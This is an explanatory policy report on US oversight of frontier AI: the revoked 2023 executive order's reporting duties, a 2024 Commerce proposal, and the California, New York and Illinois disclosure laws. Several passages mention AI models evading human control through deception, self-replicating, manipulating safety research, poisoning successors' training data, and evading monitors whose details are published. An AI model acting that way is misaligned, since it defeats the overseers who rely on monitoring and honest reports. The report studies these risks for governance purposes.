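# AI safety oversight in the United States without a mandatory federal disclosure rule

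## What the federal rules required and how they ended

AI safety oversight is the work of finding out, from outside an AI company, what its models can do, what harm they might cause and how well the company guards against that harm. Companies hold most of the information this requires. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 order), issued on October 30, 2023, gave the federal government a legal claim to some of it, but President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. No federal rule has replaced it. Three states have since passed disclosure laws, companies have made promises, and federal agencies still have some older powers they can apply to AI developers.

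The order and the state laws use the same threshold to identify the models that matter most. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) computing operations to train. Training is the process by which a model learns from data, and lawmakers use the number of operations as a rough indicator of how capable and dangerous the model might be.

### How a disclosure rule works

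A disclosure rule requires someone to hand over information they could otherwise keep private. Anyone reading such a rule has to work out who must report and to whom, what the report must contain, when it is due, and what happens to a company that doesn't file.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) is a good example of state oversight. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the law, sets out its duties. A frontier developer is anyone outside government who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. The count of computing operations used in training includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or other material change. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must publish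 a safety framework explaining how they identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the day they release a new model and report certain serious incidents to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) lists a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to do so.

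What a company can disclose depends partly on who will read the report. A report that only officials read can include trade secrets and details of the company's security. A published report lets researchers, customers and journalists check the company, but it will leave some information out. New York, for example, lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

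A coverage gap is an oversight function that the rules fail to perform, and it can be a gap in scope, content or enforcement. For example, a company with $400 million in revenue might train a frontier model and offer it in New York. The state does not require the company to publish a safety framework, because that duty begins at $500 million in revenue. This is a scope gap, because the framework requirement does not cover the company. The company must still publish a transparency report, but the report only has to cover matters such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. It does not have to address catastrophic risk. This is a content gap, because the rule covers the company but requires too little.

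New York's law has an enforcement gap. It rightly requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, but it doesn't require an outside auditor to check that they do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, recounts that the first version of the bill included mandatory third-party evaluation, which the legislature removed after fierce opposition.

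### Section 4.2, clause by clause

The reporting duties are all in section 4.2 of the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an order that also dealt with discrimination, privacy and the workplace. Biden imposed the duties through the Secretary of Commerce, who had 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, what the order called dual-use foundation models, and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster.

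The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, worked across many contexts, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. Models met the definition even if they had safeguards, so a company whose chatbot refused to discuss nerve agents still had to report if the underlying model could provide the information.

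Developers had to report on three subjects, on an ongoing basis.

Clause (A) required companies to report any "ongoing or planned activities" to train, develop or produce such a model, as well as the physical and cyber protections around the training process. Much of the clause's value came from the word "planned", which entitled the government to learn about a model before it existed.

Clause (B) required companies to report who owned a model's weights, who possessed them, and how the companies protected them. Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces from a given input. Someone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model and retrain it to drop its safeguards.

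Clause (C) covered red-teaming, which is structured testing by people who attack a system to find its flaws. Companies had to report how their models performed in red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and what they had done in response. Until NIST wrote that guidance, they had to include the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software tools to affect the physical or digital world, and a model's potential to copy or spread itself. Section 4.2 did not separately require companies to run tests, so under the interim wording a company that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons had no results to report on that subject.

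The clause on clusters required owners, whether or not they built models, to report each cluster's existence, location and computing power.

Biden left the technical thresholds to the Secretary of Commerce and set interim ones that applied until the Secretary acted. The interim threshold for models was 10^26 operations, but it was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, which brought in much smaller systems. A cluster counted if its machines sat in a single datacenter, had network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. At that maximum speed, a cluster exactly at the threshold would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs achieve only a fraction of the theoretical maximum, so the cluster test roughly identified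 facilities that could produce a frontier model in a matter of weeks.

Two other clauses covered foreigners who rent American computing power. Biden directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The rules would also require providers to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. These clauses relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Barack Obama declared in 2015.

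### The legal basis and the dispute over it

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to impose the duties on American developers and cluster owners. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president steer private industry toward military needs. Most of it concerns production, including priority for defense contracts, loans to expand factories, and stockpiling. A broad clause also lets the president require reports from any person as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the Act, and gather information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

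Commerce set out its reading of that clause in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal. The department said that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and security software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know how many companies could produce the most capable models, whether those models were reliable enough for uses where an accident could kill someone, whether an enemy could tamper with them, and whether hostile states or terrorists could turn them into weapons. The law firm Skadden (2024) accepted that the Act authorizes the department to run industry surveys, and said the proposal would add ongoing reporting to the existing survey regulations.

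Mehra (2025) made the fullest case against this reading in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Mehra granted that the information clause was a plausible source for the duties but argued that it serves only the Act's purposes, which are concrete. Presidents have used the law for minerals, pipelines, ventilators and vaccines. AI was not in short supply, and the information the order collected seemed to Mehra more useful for drafting later regulation than for securing supplies the military needs. A court might also have applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find a power of great economic or political significance in a statute unless Congress clearly granted it.

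Part of Mehra's argument relies on purposes that are not mentioned with the reporting duties in section 4.2, among them ethical development, labels for AI-made content and protection from discrimination and bias. Those purposes come from the order's opening sections on purpose and principles. Section 4.2 refers to the national defense and critical infrastructure, and its interim list of tests begins with biological weapons and software exploits. The government's case was weaker on duration. The statute's wording easily covers a single survey of an industry, but it less clearly covers an ongoing reporting duty for companies that might hold no defense contract. Even so, Mehra thought courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities as a guard against foreign adversaries, and section 4.2 was not very different from such an order. Trump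 revoked the 2023 order before any court had ruled on the question.

### The 2024 proposal for quarterly reports

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls and defense industry surveys, released its proposal on September 9, 2024. It would have required regular reports under section 4.2. On the 15th of January, April, July and October, each covered company would email the Bureau to declare any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that it had under way or planned for the next six months. The Bureau would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to follow-up questions. A company that had declared something would have to keep reporting until it had confirmed for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing more to declare.

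The proposal differed from the order in a few ways. It dropped the condition that a cluster's machines share one datacenter, which would have brought in clusters spread over several sites, and it raised the network speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some slower clusters. It left biological models to a separate survey. It also added a fourth subject for the Bureau's questions, "other information" on safety, reliability or national security risks, which would have let officials ask about almost anything. The Federal Register notice attributes this item to section 4.2, but the order lists only three subjects.

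The rules would have affected very few companies. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds, and noted that virtually no model then in use had required 10^26 operations. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if all 15 had to file. That is a trivial burden for companies able to pay for training runs of that size, and it is hard to reconcile with Mehra's suggestion that compliance might be economically significant.

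The comment period closed on October 11, 2024. In its comment, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from AI, asked the Bureau to make companies disclose unforeseen system behaviors within a week of discovering them, a requirement the draft did not include. Commerce never issued a final rule.

### What Commerce collected before the revocation

The government did get some information. On January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's 90-day deadline, the Bureau sent a survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The Federal Register notice describes the survey as mandatory and the information as responsive to section 4.2(a). But the press release issued with the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls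 the survey a pilot.

Neither document gives the number of companies that answered or any of their answers. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense, so it is hard to judge how much the government learned. The quarterly system never took effect, and the only collection under section 4.2(a) that Commerce has described publicly is one survey, sent less than a year before the revocation.

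On his first day back in office, Trump signed *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked 78 orders and memoranda, including the 2023 AI order (item ggg). The document gives no reason specific to AI. It directed two White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

Trump withdrew Biden's instructions to obtain regular reports on frontier AI, but he could not repeal the statutes behind them. The revoking order expressly preserved the authority that Congress had granted to agencies, so a president can still use the information clause of the Defense Production Act. The emergency powers behind the cloud clauses also remain available, since Trump confirmed in a March 2025 letter to Congress that the national emergency over cyberattacks was still in effect.

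### What the order never required

Section 4.2 of the 2023 order set up private reporting by a handful of companies to the Commerce Department. It did not require any company to publish a safety framework, test results or anything else, and the proposed rule would have kept all of the companies' answers confidential.

It also did not require incident reports. If a company had lost control of a model or discovered a theft of its weights on April 20, its next quarterly notice would not have been due until July 15, and that notice would have covered training runs and clusters. The Bureau would have learned of the incident only if the company's answers to its questions happened to reveal it.

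The rules also did not require independent audits. Companies described their own security and submitted their own test results. The Defense Production Act allows officials to inspect a company's records and premises, but section 4.2 did not direct them to do so. The section gave Commerce no power to delay or block a model, whatever the reports contained.

The revocation in January 2025 ended the government's right to early notice of training runs, and its access to information about who held model weights and how securely, unpublished test results, and the locations of large computing clusters. No federal rule had ever required frontier developers to make public disclosures, report incidents or undergo audits, and the states have mostly worked on these requirements. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois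 as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws did little to restore the information about clusters. California and New York place duties only on model developers, as CSIS notes, so a company that owns a vast datacenter but trains no models does not have to report to them.

### What is in force now

California's SB 53 came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

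New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk and the New York State Senate's official statute page (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version in December 2025 and the final version on March 27, 2026. Companies can now register through a state portal, but their duties begin in January. Because the portal had just opened, Chip Dispatch wrote in November 2026 as though the law had already taken effect.

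Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Unlike the other two laws, it requires annual audits by independent third parties (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Michigan and Massachusetts have discussed similar bills.

The Trump administration came close to imposing a federal mandate in the spring of 2026. In April, the developer Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and White House officials began to consider a government review of the most capable models before release. According to CSIS, the executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary framework, in which participating companies give the government early access to their models. The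 White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, is also voluntary. California's law is the only one of the five instruments below that is binding today.

| Instrument | Key dates | What it provides | Binding on December 5, 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in force since January 1, 2026 | Published safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports to the state | Yes |
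| New York RAISE Act | Final version signed March 27, 2026; in force from January 1, 2027 | Much the same, plus registration with the state | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026; in force from January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | Much the same, plus annual independent audits | No |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Issued June 2026 | Early government access to models from companies that choose to take part | No; voluntary |
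| The Accord | Signed September 29, 2026 | Commitments by six companies | No; voluntary |

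## Knowing which models exist, including unreleased ones

Officials can't ask for a model's test results until they know the model exists. Notice means that someone outside the company knows a model is in training or in use, though they may know little about its risk. If a company announces a large training run for March, outsiders know a model is coming, but not whether it will be able to help a terrorist make a virus.

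The 2023 order gave the government notice before training, because companies had to report planned runs. The state laws mostly apply at release. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. New York and Illinois define deployment almost the same way. A company can therefore finish a frontier model, let outside testers try it and use it in its own work for a year without publishing a report on it. A large developer must have a safety framework on its website during that year, but the framework describes procedures and doesn't have to name any models.

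### How to count training operations

The three state laws apply only to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good approximation of the total:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it processes during training. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large database of AI models, explains why training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

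A model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10^13) comes out just above the line:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

With 16 trillion tokens the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, and the model would fall outside all three laws. Nobody thinks the last four trillion tokens make a model dangerous. But computing power is a reasonable trigger for early notice, which has to rely on something knowable in advance. A developer can calculate the total before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists.

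Computing power is a much weaker guide to risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate computing power, cites Hooker's argument that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds written into law are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". This objection applies more strongly to the state laws than to the 2023 order, which let the Commerce Department reset the threshold itself. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but can only recommend changes to the Legislature.

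### Models the threshold misses

On July 27, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI posted the weights of its Kimi K3 model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that anyone can download, modify and run it. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) compares Kimi K3 to Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models.

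K3 is one of the most capable models in the world, but it may not legally be a frontier model because its training may have used too little compute. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and if all of them worked on every token, Moonshot would have crossed the threshold after about 6 trillion tokens. But K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, and Epoch AI's method counts only those active parameters. A commenter on *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, a LessWrong post, put the active parameters at about 65 billion. At that figure, training on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, roughly an eighth of the threshold, and Moonshot would need about 256 trillion tokens to reach it. The 65 billion is one person's figure, and the calculation leaves out later stages of training. But even with three times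 as many active parameters, a 30-trillion-token run would be far below the threshold.

As training methods improve, more capable models will fall below a fixed compute threshold. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3*, reports that K3 turns computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. If that holds at larger scales, a model that would have needed 10^26 operations with the old methods now needs 4 × 10^25. Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, and it projects tens to hundreds of models above 10^26 operations by 2030. A fixed threshold will increasingly cover models that are no longer at the frontier and miss efficient ones that are.

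A lower threshold would do little about K3, because the model is foreign and its weights are already public. Fortune wrote about K3 on July 16, so the public knew about it at least eleven days before the weights came out, but American officials had no right to know about it before the public did. New York's law covers any frontier model operating even partly in the state, so it could apply to a larger Chinese model, but New York would have to collect its fines from a company in Beijing. American firms that only host the model have no duties under these laws, because they didn't train it. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that platforms such as Databricks were expected to offer K3 once the weights were out.

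A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model probably also falls outside the California and New York laws. Both define a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, and fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training run.

Some developers use a lot of computing power on a model after its initial training. The state laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for successes, but they don't count inference, the computation a model uses each time it runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 if the model reasons at length or samples many answers. The developer pays for the extra inference at every use, so the method is expensive for a product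 with millions of customers but much more attractive for a company that runs a few thousand copies on its own research.

*Beyond Training* also describes other ways to stay below the compute threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos identified, including reusing parts of existing models and expanding a smaller one. Compute is even harder to count when a developer trains on another model's output. According to Fortune, the American developer Thinking Machines used the earlier Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the training data for its Inkling model. The state laws don't say whether the operations another model uses to produce training data count toward the new model's total.

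The $500 million revenue threshold leaves a gap here, as it does with safety frameworks. A laboratory funded by investors that has no revenue files no summaries of internal risk and no ownership statement, even if it trains a model far above the compute threshold. If it never releases the model, it owes the states no report unless there is a critical safety incident. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would widen the gap. It would exclude developers with revenue of $50 million or less even from the basic duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with the state laws.

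### Models that stay inside the company

Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a model available only within the organization that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader definition that includes any model a developer uses for privileged tasks, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the company's computing systems, even if customers can use the same model. The broader definition is more useful for oversight because a released model that can change its developer's code poses a different risk from the same model answering questions in a chat window.

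Companies often remove safeguards for internal work. Researchers may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model edit code or launch training runs. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model with unintended goals, or one an attacker had compromised, could manipulate safety research, plant vulnerabilities in software or poison its successor's training data.

AI models already do a lot of the work of developing new models. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Anthropic also reported that staff using its Mythos Preview model became four times as productive on average. OpenAI's researchers have used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. When models do much of a laboratory's research, a flaw in one model can spread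 to the next before anyone outside the laboratory has seen either.

Regulators can learn about a public product from customers who complain about it, researchers who probe it and competitors who study it. An internal model gets none of this outside scrutiny, and Kwon and Casper point out that regulators can then face a circular problem. To show that a law applies, an agency may need to know how much computing power a company used and what it does with the model, but it can demand those facts only after it has shown that the law applies.

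The state laws require a large developer's framework to explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, and how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". No state defines "extensively", and a model can go from an experiment to something the whole company relies on so gradually that no one can say when the change happened. California's wording is still clearer than the European Union's. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) finds that the EU's AI Act does not plainly state whether it covers internal models.

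### California's confidential summaries

SB 53's main source of information about unreleased models is a summary that large frontier developers send to the California Office of Emergency Services. The summary must cover "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of the company's frontier models. Developers must send it every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule.

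The law doesn't list what a summary must contain, so a developer doesn't have to name or count its models, describe what they can do or attach test results. The word "any" also lets a company send very little, because a company that made no assessment during the quarter has nothing to summarize. The company must still describe in its framework how it assesses internal risk and follow that framework, which offers some protection against this.

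Quarterly filings can also reach the state late. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview's behavior before giving staff wide access to the model. If a company decided to give staff that kind of access on January 5 and filed at the end of the quarter, the state would learn of the decision almost three months later.

The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The office's required yearly public report covers only incidents. Kwon and Casper write that California officials may pass reports to other agencies, but the clause they cite lists incident reports and employees' reports, not internal-use summaries, so it is unclear whether the office could send a worrying summary to the federal government.

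Secrecy probably makes companies more candid, and a detailed public account of a model's internal access could help an attacker. But secrecy also prevents anyone outside the office from comparing a summary with what later happens. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a false statement, but SB 53 gives the office no right to the underlying test data or any other means of checking whether a statement is true.

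### Ownership filings in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois require similar summaries and add a registry of companies. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill behind the final RAISE Act, bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, has almost the same rule.

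The statement gives the company's names, its main address, its offices in the state and three contacts. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, so a company with no owner that large lists nobody.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Three months, or another schedule the state accepts | Three months, or another schedule the state accepts |
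| Express power to share the summaries with other agencies | No | Yes | No |
| Ownership statement | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Public list of developers that have filed | No | Yes | Yes |

The registries partly solve Kwon and Casper's circular problem, since companies have to identify themselves. A company with large revenue must file before training its first frontier model in New York, which can give the state early notice. After that, it can train more models without telling the state, because the statement it files identifies the developer and not its models. Training and using a model entirely in Texas doesn't require a company to file.

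New York could fix much of this without a new law. The state's AI office decides what the statement must contain and can also write rules for additional reporting, so it could apparently ask every developer for a list of its frontier models, including those in training. Illinois also lets its emergency management agency decide what the statement must contain. The penalty is small, though. At $1,000 a day, a company that never filed would owe $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company the rule covers.

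### What developers could disclose about internal use

SB 53 leaves the content of its summaries open. Charnock and colleagues propose four categories of information to include: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

On capabilities, a developer would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones, how the internal models score on tests of AI research skill, and what share of its internal computation those models use. This would help outsiders see how quickly the company is progressing. It could also reveal the company's research strategy. News that one laboratory had moved most of its computing power to internal research might push rivals to do the same. Under the proposal, developers would publish rough or delayed figures and give regulators the details.

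Usage covers the tasks the models perform, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies may worry that their answers will expose trade secrets or make them look bad. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality can't fully resolve the second worry, because a regulator may be alarmed by what it reads.

Information about safety mitigations covers monitoring, human approval, and the results of attempts to defeat both. Publication is most dangerous here, because a precise description of a monitoring system would help an attacker, or the model itself, evade it. Information about governance covers prohibited uses, who has access, and how the company responds to worrying behavior. A subtler risk here is that a company required to publish its findings may look less hard for problems, or may cite a competitor's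 weaker rules to excuse its own.

If companies won't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: the behaviors a company monitors and its planned responses, how much its internal and public models differ in capability, its safety mitigations, and the share of training changes that experts review. They want a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

The item on differing capabilities would help a regulator most in learning which models exist, because an honest answer would reveal any unreleased model well ahead of the company's products. Anthropic showed that such disclosure is possible when it published test results for Mythos before releasing it. The authors also considered asking how many internal deployments a company has at any one time, but decided that this was a lower priority. That is reasonable if the aim is to understand risk, but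 a regulator might not learn how many models there are even from a full set of answers.

Charnock and colleagues accept that reports are hard to verify but believe developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because written claims may later be shown to be false. This argument is stronger for public documents than for confidential summaries, which only a few officials will see.

### Employees as a source

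Employees may be the only people who know about an unreleased model and have no business reason to hide it. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger, and from using contracts to silence them. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Protected reports can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act, but not to journalists.

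Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update anyone who files a report every month, and share the reports with directors every quarter. In court, an employee has to show only that reporting contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. From 2027, the attorney general will publish anonymized yearly summaries of employee reports, as the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains.

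These protections are strong, but they cover only the small group of employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models but has no such role can rely on California's general whistleblower law to report a violation. But an unannounced model usually isn't a violation, because no state makes a company announce a new training run. An employee who knows that a powerful model exists but has no specific evidence of danger therefore probably has no protection for disclosing it.

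Illinois copied most of California's whistleblower section, including protecting only risk staff, but left out the rules on legal fees and the burden of proof. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Illinois law's start date as January 1, 2027. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on the state's general employment law.

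Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI safety. Older federal statutes protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, so they could help an employee who reports that a publicly traded company lied to investors about a model. The Great American AI Act would forbid retaliation against employees who report violations of federal AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. On its own, that protection would cover little, because frontier developers currently have no federal disclosure duty to violate.

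### Estimates from outside

Researchers can sometimes estimate how much computing power was used to train a model without the company's help. Epoch AI prefers to count operations with the formula above. If the company doesn't publish the parameter and token counts, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the share of that speed they actually reach, typically 30% to 50%. For OpenAI's 2020 model ImageGPT, 2,500 days of chip time at 125 trillion operations per second and 30% utilization gave about 8.1 × 10^21 operations. When the hardware is also secret, Epoch AI compares the model's test scores with those of models whose training computing power it knows.

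Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they might be. It is 90% confident that a "confident" estimate is within a factor of three of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of ten and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. It gives its estimate for GPT-4, which relied on secondhand reports, as an example of a speculative one.

These ranges matter near a legal threshold. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. With a factor-of-three error, the true figure would be at least 1.7 × 10^26, still above the threshold. With a factor of ten, it could be as low as 5 × 10^25, and the model might not legally be a frontier model. Epoch AI also records fine-tuning separately from its main training total, while the state laws include it, so a model listed below the threshold can still exceed it under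 those laws.

Outside estimates are good enough for a regulator to decide which released models to ask about. They are far less useful for unannounced models, which have no published specifications or public test scores. The nearest substitute is to track developers' chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use for research, training and inference. A sudden rise in one company's training capacity would be a reason to ask what it was building, but it wouldn't show whether the company was training one very large model or a dozen smaller ones.

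## Risk frameworks and test results before release

Outsiders who know that a model exists still need evidence of what it can do and what keeps people from misusing it. They need this evidence before release, because a company can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded or undo an attack that its model helped with.

The evidence comes in three forms that people often confuse. In a safety framework, a company explains how it will test its models and what it will do if the results are bad. In a transparency report, the company states what it did for a particular model. Test data, or access to the model itself, lets someone else check whether that statement is right.

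Suppose a company's framework says it will test whether each model can help someone make nerve agents, and will add safeguards to any model that scores above 50%. In its next transparency report, the company reports that its new model scored 30%. Readers can see that the company followed its plan, but they cannot check the score. An outsider with the model and the test questions could repeat the test, and might find that better instructions raise the score to 60%.

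The state laws require frameworks and transparency reports, but they don't require developers to give officials a model to test before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests some models before release, but only because their developers have agreed.

### What California requires companies to publish

SB 53's publication duties are all in one section of state law, the California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025). A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects:

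1. building national, international and industry standards into the framework
2. setting thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
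6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
7. protecting unreleased weights from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure that staff carry out all of these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The company only has to describe its approach to each subject. It could apparently write, for instance, that it hires outside testers when its own staff think they would be useful.

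Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, summarizes the law's definition of catastrophic risk as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the definition excludes harm from information that is already public. This exclusion is sensible for a model that repeats a page from a chemistry textbook, but it is harder to apply to a model that combines scattered public facts into instructions a novice can follow.

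A company must review its framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification. The wording seems to let a company loosen its framework on March 1, release a model under the looser rules on March 5, and tell the public about the change on March 31.

A developer must publish the transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, uses and types of output, along with the developer's website and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card, the long technical document that many companies already publish with a new model, satisfies the requirement if it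 contains this information.

The law sets no minimum length or level of detail for the summaries. A company could probably comply with a few sentences naming the risks it assessed and stating that the model stayed below every threshold. It wouldn't have to publish the test questions, the scores, or how hard its testers tried to bring out dangerous abilities.

California allows redactions on much the same grounds as New York. Companies have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

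### Companies set their own safety standard

SB 53 doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be. A company that sets high thresholds and plans weak safeguards obeys the law if it publishes that plan and follows it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that companies need to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

California's legislators chose this approach after Governor Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill in 2024, SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch", relying on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. Lawmakers wrote in the opening findings of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion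 to foreseeable risks, but the section on frameworks and reports doesn't make such care a duty.

Companies' own standards can differ greatly from the law's definitions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That dollar figure is at least a hundred times the one in SB 53, so "severe" in the framework describes far greater harm than "catastrophic" does in the law. OpenAI said that it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get the most attention, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

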